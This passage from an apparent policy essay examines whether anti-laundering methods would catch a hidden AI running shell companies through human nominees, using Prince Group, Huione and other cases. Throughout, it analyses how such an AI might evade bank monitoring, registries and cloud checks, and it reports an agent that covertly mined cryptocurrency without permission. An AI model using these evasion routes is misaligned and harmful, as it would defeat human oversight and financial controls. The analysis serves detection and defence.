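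Journalists and human rights groups had also reported for years on workers trapped in Cambodian compounds, and the Treasury cites public reporting that linked some of these compounds to Prince Group. An informant may also have prompted the investigation, since prosecutors have internal ledgers and private messages and have not explained how they got them. Blockchain analysis seems less likely to have come first, because investigators would have needed a reason to examine these particular addresses.

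Publicity alone did not stop the group. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that executives bribed officials in return for warnings of police raids, and that one associate boasted that crackdowns never affected the group. A hidden AI would probably lack this protection, but it might not need it if its income were lawful.

### Sanctions on a whole network

On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on 146 people and companies connected to Prince Group. They included 117 affiliated businesses, most of them offshore shell companies with no apparent activity. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on the list, and banks froze the group's accounts. Britain imposed its own sanctions at the same time.

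US sanctions also automatically cover any company that is at least 50% owned by people or companies on the sanctions list, counting their stakes together. This partly solves the problem of groups that move assets to a sister company when regulators catch one of them, because the authorities don't have to find and name every sister company first. But the rule depends on ownership, so if an AI controlled 20 companies, each with a different human owner, sanctions on one would not automatically cover the other 19.

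The first list was also incomplete. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* added nine people and 26 companies. One of the nine was Hu Xiaowei, the group's alleged second-in-command, whom the Treasury had already sanctioned under another name. Several of his subordinates had been directors or officers of more than one of his companies, and one controlled 11 British companies. Someone who knew one of these names could have searched company registers for the rest.

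### Cutting off Huione

Authorities can also target a service that many launderers use. Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FinCEN. The U.S. Treasury attributes $37 million of this to North Korean thefts and $336 million to online scams, but does not break down the rest. Prince Group used Huione to move and consolidate its money.

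In October 2025 FinCEN barred US banks from holding accounts for Huione and required them to take reasonable steps to block payments involving Huione that come through other foreign banks. A measure like this affects all of a launderer's customers at once, so investigators don't have to identify each customer's shell companies.

Huione tried to get around the ban. In June 2026, FinCEN proposed extending the ban to a firm called H-Pay and any successor, and the FBI seized some of Huione's infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. An AI might not need a launderer, but it could depend on a careless company service provider or nominee agency. Action against that firm could expose or disrupt several of the AI's companies at once.

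### Arrests and the disputed bitcoin

Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, so a US trial is unlikely for now. He reportedly faces a new charge there that could carry the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*).

Singapore has pursued the group's money. By June its police had seized assets worth $465 million and were investigating two men, according to The Star's *Singapore probing two men linked to Prince Group after US sanctions* (2026). In August, The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) identified associates the US indictment had not named and reported that they held significant assets in Singapore. Police arrested Karen Chen at Singapore's airport on 5 November. The planned charges concerned a false agreement that one of her companies submitted to take over a property lease, according to Singh's *Woman linked to Cambodia-based scam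 syndicate Prince Holding Group to be charged* (2026). This is a much narrower accusation than running a laundering network, and prosecutors may be able to prove it without tracing any bitcoin.

Ownership of the seized bitcoin is harder to settle. Someone took the coins from Lubian in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. They hardly moved until mid-2024, and the US government revealed in October 2025 that it had them. It has not explained how it got them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). A Chinese state agency has accused the United States of carrying out the hack. In March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case, and prosecutors replied that he had no standing to make the request.

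A federal court allowed hundreds of people injured in the 9/11 attacks to pursue the coins as alleged Iranian property, according to Setty's (2026) *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin*. Fraud victims have had less success. The Justice Department rejected many of their claims, partly because they could not connect their losses to these coins, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. The laundering may therefore have kept these victims from recovering their money, even though the government holds the coins.

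ICIJ points out that some of the most specific frauds in the prosecutors' complaint took place in 2021 and 2022, after the coins had left Lubian. It also found that two photographs that prosecutors presented in the indictment as evidence of the group's violence apparently had nothing to do with the group. These problems don't disprove the rest of the case, but they are good reasons to wait for the court to rule before treating the bitcoin as stolen money.

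About three-fifths of the bitcoin that the FBI traced in detail consisted wholly or mostly of newly mined coins, so the ledger shows no theft behind it. To connect it to fraud, prosecutors need company and bank records showing that stolen money paid for the mines. The U.S. Department of Justice describes one shell company that sent Warp Data more than $60 million, but those payments began in November 2022, almost two years after the coins disappeared from Lubian.

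## Which detection methods would work against an AI

In many of the human schemes, the evidence used to build the case was different from what prompted the investigation. An AI that never prompted an investigation might never face that kind of evidence.

### How the human schemes came to light

| Case | Size | How long it ran | What started the investigation | What built the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
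| Danske Bank in Estonia | About €200 billion | Almost nine years | An employee compared a client's public accounts with the bank's records; press stories later forced a full inquiry | The bank's payments and emails, and its false answers to US banks |
| Russian Laundromat | About $20 billion | Four years | A newspaper story about a $300 million court debt | Court orders and leaked bank records |
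| Prince Group (unproven) | $15 billion in disputed bitcoin | About ten years, allegedly | Not disclosed; victims led to the best-documented early case | The ledger, exchange records and Chen Zhi's own files |
| Chapman laptop farm | $17 million | Three years | Shared address and foreign logins, reportedly | Seized laptops and her messages |
| Massachusetts IT workers | At least $5 million | Almost four years | Not disclosed | Bank transfers and company accounts |
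| Emperors Club | Four people convicted | Not given | A bank's report on a customer's unusual transfers | Payments traced to a shell company |
| Automarket Europe group | Five companies, one claiming £642 million in turnover | Not given | A referral from the British company register | False accounts and auditors who knew nothing about them |

These schemes lasted so long because of inaction as well as concealment. Russia's central bank warned about the Estonian accounts in 2007, and journalists wrote about Cambodian scam compounds for years before anyone charged Chen. An AI could therefore operate for a long time even if it were detectable, if investigators always had more urgent work.

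Payment records helped build most of these cases, but only the Emperors Club case clearly began with a bank's report. People uncovered the two largest schemes when they noticed something absurd, such as a dormant company with a busy bank account or a private citizen who owed $300 million.

The table can include only schemes that somebody caught, so it underrepresents groups that spend modestly, which a quiet AI would resemble. Suppose 100 groups hide money, and 20 of them spend it lavishly. If investigators catch half of the lavish groups and 5% of the other 80, they catch ten lavish groups and four modest ones. Someone who studied only those 14 cases would conclude that launderers usually give themselves away by spending, although 80 of the 100 groups live modestly.

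On the other hand, the table may undercount cases that started with a bank's report, because these reports are confidential and prosecutors often don't disclose what led them to a suspect.

### Six methods and four questions

The four questions set out earlier are whether a detection method can start a case, whether it needs an underlying crime, whether it relies on a human weakness, and whether it still works when companies are cheap to copy.

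| Method | Can it start a case? | Does it work without a crime? | Does it work without human weakness? | Does it cope with many companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Poorly |
| Registry cross-matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if details recur |
| Network analysis | Yes, with pooled data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blockchain tracing | Rarely | Yes | Mostly | Yes, up to an exchange |
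| Insiders and leaks | Yes | Partly | Insiders no, leaks sometimes | Leaks do |
| Victims and informants | Yes | Rarely | Victims yes, informants no | Poorly |

**Bank reporting** would be a weak way to detect an AI with lawful income. Bankers look for payments that make no sense for the business, and an AI running an honest software firm would make few of them. It could also learn the warning signs in advance. FATF's *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* warns that criminals could train AI on official guidance and published cases so that it avoids the red flags, and could use records of ordinary customers' payments to generate transactions that look statistically normal.

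FATF describes a bank that detected a fictitious business. The bank's monitoring flagged the company for abnormal payments, so the bank asked for photographs of the premises. Software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The check worked because someone had reused material, which an AI could avoid by generating new pictures for every company. However, an AI could not easily fool an inspector who visited the address.

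Financial intelligence units also receive reports they cannot match across borders, according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which presents the findings of a summit of officials, banks, technology firms and campaigners. Bank records would still be essential once something else had started a case.

**Registry cross-matching** would do better, because contradictions and shared details appear in a register whatever the source of the money. It becomes more effective as the AI adds companies, so it could limit the size of a hidden group but would probably miss a small one. It also requires a bulk-searchable register, which Britain has, but the United States has largely abandoned its own and Europe restricts access.

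**Network analysis** looks like the most promising of the six, because it can connect companies through their payments even if their register entries have nothing in common. FATF lists it among the techniques that might counter automated laundering. Some financial intelligence units also advise firms to look for customers who share a device, and for IP addresses that don't fit a customer's profile. These clues could connect nominees who have never met. The AI could rent separate servers, but paying for them would create further links.

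The main weakness of network analysis is access to data. No bank sees the whole payment network, and trials in which banks train models together have covered only a few institutions. Without pooled payment data or a close substitute, it can mainly help investigators who already have a suspect.

**Blockchain tracing** works on both lawful and criminal money, and investigators can follow thousands of addresses as easily as ten. But it seldom gives them a reason to start an investigation. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) notes that the ledger may not show whether an agent or a human made a payment. The paper identifies exchanges as the main points of control. Issuers of stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds.

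An AI might never need a cryptocurrency exchange, because it could earn and spend cryptocurrency without converting any of it to dollars. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency as payment for AI models and servers.

The rules for identifying who sends and receives these payments are also incomplete. According to ANI's *FATF Warns Criminals Exploit Gaps in Virtual Asset Rules, Urges Action* (2026), 83% of surveyed jurisdictions have passed a "Travel Rule", which makes exchanges pass on the names of senders and recipients, but they apply it unevenly. Decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain replaces the bank or exchange, is much less regulated. ANI's *FATF Warns on Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals, Urges Global Action* (2026) reports that 93% of jurisdictions have not implemented FATF's standards for it. FATF also found that many supposedly decentralised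 services still have someone in charge whom regulators can approach.

Tracing would therefore be good for mapping an AI's assets once somebody had found one of its wallets, but it would not work against an AI that kept its money in a bank.

**Insiders and leaks** would be only somewhat less effective against an AI, because they can come from outside the companies they expose. The whistleblower Howard Wilkinson worked for Danske, not for the shell companies that used it, and the Panama Papers came from a law firm that formed companies for others. An AI's companies would also depend on banks and service providers with human staff, and one leak from a provider could expose hundreds of companies at once. However, nobody can count on a leak, and employees have to notice something wrong before they can report it. A company with accurate accounts and a truthful owner may never look wrong to them.

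**Reports from victims and informants** depend more than any other detection method on how the AI earns its money. FinCEN found that victims often expose cryptocurrency investment scams before the blockchain payment, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026). In another case that FATF describes, complaints from the public helped an intelligence unit find a share fraud that used fake news broadcasts. An AI that drifted into fraud would create such victims and probably wouldn't stay hidden for long. If its income were lawful, only its helpers could inform on it.

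### Fewer human mistakes

An AI would not give itself away through conscience, greed, quarrels or lavish spending. It might also wait years before using its money, which few criminals want to do.

If it still needed human fronts, some of these weaknesses would return. Suppose each front has a 5% chance each year of confessing, quarrelling with someone or attracting attention. With one front, the AI has a 95% chance of getting through the year. With the 37 people that 183 companies might require, the chance that at least one gives something away is

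$$1 - 0.95^{37} \approx 85\%$$

That figure is too high if most of the fronts know nothing. If only 12 of the 37 had anything to reveal, the chance would fall to about 46%. One confession might also expose only a few companies. Investigators would then need to connect those to the rest, which is another reason to value network analysis.

An AI would also make its own mistakes, as Claudius did when it invented a payment account. Copies of one model might make the same odd mistake in every company they ran, which human accomplices would be unlikely to do. These mistakes can prompt investigations for now, but they should become rarer as models improve, whereas people fronting for an AI will probably remain about as unreliable as they are today.

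### Fifty thousand false alarms

Tests for hidden AI-run companies would have the same problem with false alarms as tests for money-laundering payments, because both are rare. If a hidden AI ran 500 of a country's 5 million companies, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 450 AI-run companies and about 50,000 others.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run by a hidden AI | 500 | 450 |
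| All other companies | 4,999,500 | 49,995 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 50,445 |

Only about one in 112 of the flagged companies is a real case. If an analyst took one day to check each flagged company, the whole list would take about 229 years of work, at 220 working days a year.

A second test would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it were as accurate as the first, it would leave 405 real cases and about 500 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining companies would be real cases. But the errors would probably be related, since a one-person software business with no office and few phone calls might fail both tests for the same innocent reasons. If 20% of the first test's false alarms also failed the second, about 10,000 innocent companies would remain, and only 4% of the companies on the list would be real cases.

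But investigators may not have to check the whole list. If they picked 1,000 of the original 50,445 at random, they should find about nine real cases in roughly four and a half years of work. If the 500 companies belonged to ten groups of 50, each under a different AI, nine random finds would on average reach about six of the groups. Investigators could then follow payments and shared details to the other members. This works only if the companies in each group are connected and an analyst can recognise an AI-run company after a day's work.

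The second condition may be the harder one. Plenty of honest owners now let an AI make most of their decisions, so an analyst would have to show that the AI was pursuing goals its owner did not share.

### Records held by AI and cloud companies

An AI has to run on somebody's computers, which creates evidence that human launderers don't leave. A developer that serves a model over the internet may have records of the instructions and decisions behind a company, while the company's bank sees only the payments. Developers already act on some of this information. OpenAI, for example, banned accounts over job applications that resembled North Korean IT worker schemes.

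Developers are also well placed to notice an agent that starts acquiring resources on their own systems. Marino and Juels mention that researchers developing agents at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that one had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining cryptocurrency on a developer's computers is much simpler than running companies, but this agent did try to acquire something of value without permission, and no bank or company register would have shown it.

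Usage records would miss an AI that ran an openly available model on its own hardware, because no developer would have any record of its work. *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, says that small models may come to run offline on people's own devices. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Anthropic research from October 2026 whose title suggests that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Private hardware would still leave evidence, since someone has to buy it, house it and pay for electricity, but that evidence would be spread across many small suppliers instead of a few large firms.

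Customer checks by cloud firms would partly cover this gap by identifying whoever rents servers to run an open model. These checks currently seem weaker than those at banks, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. Stricter checks would reveal who pays for the computing power and could let cloud firms spot one person behind many accounts.

A nominee could pass a cloud firm's identity checks too. Cloud firms would contribute more by comparing their customers with one another than by rechecking a genuine passport that a bank has already checked. They might reasonably limit the checks to large purchases, since $75 a day of model use looks like an ordinary bill for a small firm. An AI could then divide a large purchase among many companies, but it would need more nominees and risk creating more links between the companies.

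### Identifiers and payments for agents

A more direct approach is to give the agent an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. People dealing with an instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. Arbel and colleagues classify this as a proposal for thin identity, the link between an AI's actions and a human.

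Businesses already have technical identifiers for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists several, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and describes the technology as maturing quickly. These identifiers can show that an agent exists and that a system gave it permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. The paper therefore proposes a public register that links each agent to a legal person. Organisations would admit only registered agents.

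Identifiers for AI agents would make it easier to trace honest agents that cause accidents. A hidden AI would not show one, and anyone who thought it was human would have no reason to ask for one. Even honest firms would struggle to register every agent, because employees often use agents their managers don't know about.

New payment standards have the same limitation. Marino and Juels describe two published, open standards: x402, which lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which a consortium of payment companies introduced for agents paying by various means. An x402 payment could leave a trail on a public ledger, and the coin's issuer might be able to freeze the money, but the ledger would not include anyone's name. AP2 is designed to record what a user authorised an agent to buy, which could help an investigator compare the agent's purchases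 with its instructions.

That comparison would reveal an agent that exceeded a clear instruction, but much less about one whose owner had told it to run the business as it saw fit. Qu and colleagues also see AP2 and x402 as examples of how agents could pay without human involvement, so the standards could make a self-funding AI easier to run as well as easier to trace. An AI with a company debit card could make payments without using either standard.

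### Banks that block outside agents

In October 2026 three of the largest US banks restricted AI agents' access to accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give some services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has settled who is liable for payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase mentioned the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" and will keep outside agents off its systems until its own protective tools are ready.

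Some AI agents already get past banks' blocks. Banks have detected unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, often because customers gave the agents their passwords, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that some agents attempted transactions. Banks can evidently recognise at least some logins as made by software, though they can't tell how many they miss. These detections would be a valuable clue if banks recorded them and compared them across accounts.

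A block has the same limit as Meow's approval steps, because an agent can still tell a human what to send. The reported restrictions also focus mainly on consumer rather than business accounts.

Banks may not keep the restrictions for long, because they impose them partly to protect their deposits and not only for safety. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Agents could move that money to accounts that pay more, and matching a 3% rate would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. If banks find a way to keep their deposits and settle the question of liability, they may allow agents again, and an agent's login would then no longer be suspicious.

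### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have begun to discuss AI agents, though mostly as tools for human criminals or conveniences for customers. In October 2025, FATF announced that it had agreed a paper on how criminals could exploit AI agents and other new technology (FATF, 2025). The finished *Horizon Scan* warns of "fully automated laundering pipelines" that criminal organisations could run with little human oversight. The agents might find weak points in the financial system, reroute payments to avoid scrutiny and adapt to controls.

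FATF also describes more detailed scenarios. In one, agents make small purchases and move money between accounts when the risk is lowest. In another, they recruit and manage hundreds of people who lend their bank accounts. Every scenario has a human criminal behind the agents. FATF does not consider an AI that accumulates money for goals of its own, and it treats AI with broad, human-like reasoning as theoretical. It also notes that AI has no consistent, enforceable global standard. But FATF's existing rules require firms to assess the risks of new technology, so a bank could ask whether software might control a customer without waiting for a new standard.

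Some national authorities have passed on the warning. In March 2026, the Singapore Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026) drew regulated dealers' attention to the paper.

Britain's FCA is trying both to encourage agents and to guard against them. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) credits the FCA's approach with helping British banks get ahead of European rivals in trials of agents for customers, and notes uncertainty about how the EU's AI Act will treat agents in finance. In March 2026 the FCA committed to considering whether payment rules should change to support agents, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). It is doing this with the British Treasury, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

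The FCA was more worried in its horizon scan that June. It sees a growing possibility that one motivated person could run thousands of agents "with minimal cost, effort or risk of detection". It also warns that misaligned or manipulated agents could carry out thousands of transactions in seconds, faster than firms could supervise them. The FCA presents these as plausible developments, not as predictions or guidance. Transaction speed would be a poor sign of quiet accumulation, because an AI that wanted to stay hidden could make payments at an ordinary pace.

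The US Federal Reserve declined to comment on the banks' restrictions, though Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed them. Officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who pays when something goes wrong. Clarifying the law would help customers whose agents misbehave, but would not necessarily help anyone detect misbehaviour that the customer never notices.

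### Privacy and cost

The methods that work best against a hidden AI need more data about everyone else. Pooled payment records would reveal people's illnesses, politics and relationships, and would attract thieves. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that FinCEN took systems offline in November 2026 to investigate an intrusion, but kept its portal for banks' filings running.

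Analysts don't always need to put the data in one place. The two transaction counts that Losavio and Fenoglio tested would be enough to improve an alert, though probably not to reconstruct a network of 183 companies. Investigators could ask a court for the detailed records once the shared counts gave them a specific reason to.

Model providers' records raise a bigger privacy problem than payment records because people tell chatbots more private things. Routine searches for suspicious businesses would expose many conversations to find very few hidden AIs. Providers could instead start with less sensitive information, such as which accounts share a payment card, and read conversations only when several independent signs point to the same group of accounts. This approach would miss some cases, but a broader search would also miss some if it produced more alerts than anyone could check.

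Cost is the other main objection. GCFFC puts spending on financial crime compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations remain small and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. In the US, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and extend the rules to cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

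Comparing existing records would cost less than collecting new ones, and the better methods for detecting an AI also require it. GCFFC concludes that the data and tools needed to fight financial crime already exist but are rarely used together, partly because banks believe the law forbids them to share information when it often doesn't.

False alarms also harm honest people. FinCEN cautions that banks' filings can include lawful activity and do not verify a crime, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026). If banks closed the account of every flagged company in the example above, 49,995 innocent firms would lose their accounts to stop 450 guilty ones. A flag should first lead to an inexpensive, reversible step, such as calling a customer or visiting the address.

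Mass surveillance to find hidden AI-run companies is hard to justify when nobody has confirmed that one exists. Searchable registers, comparisons between banks and better checks on nominees are much easier to justify, because they would help catch human criminals even if no AI ever tried to hide its money. Searching AI users' conversations would help less against ordinary laundering, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that the threat is real.
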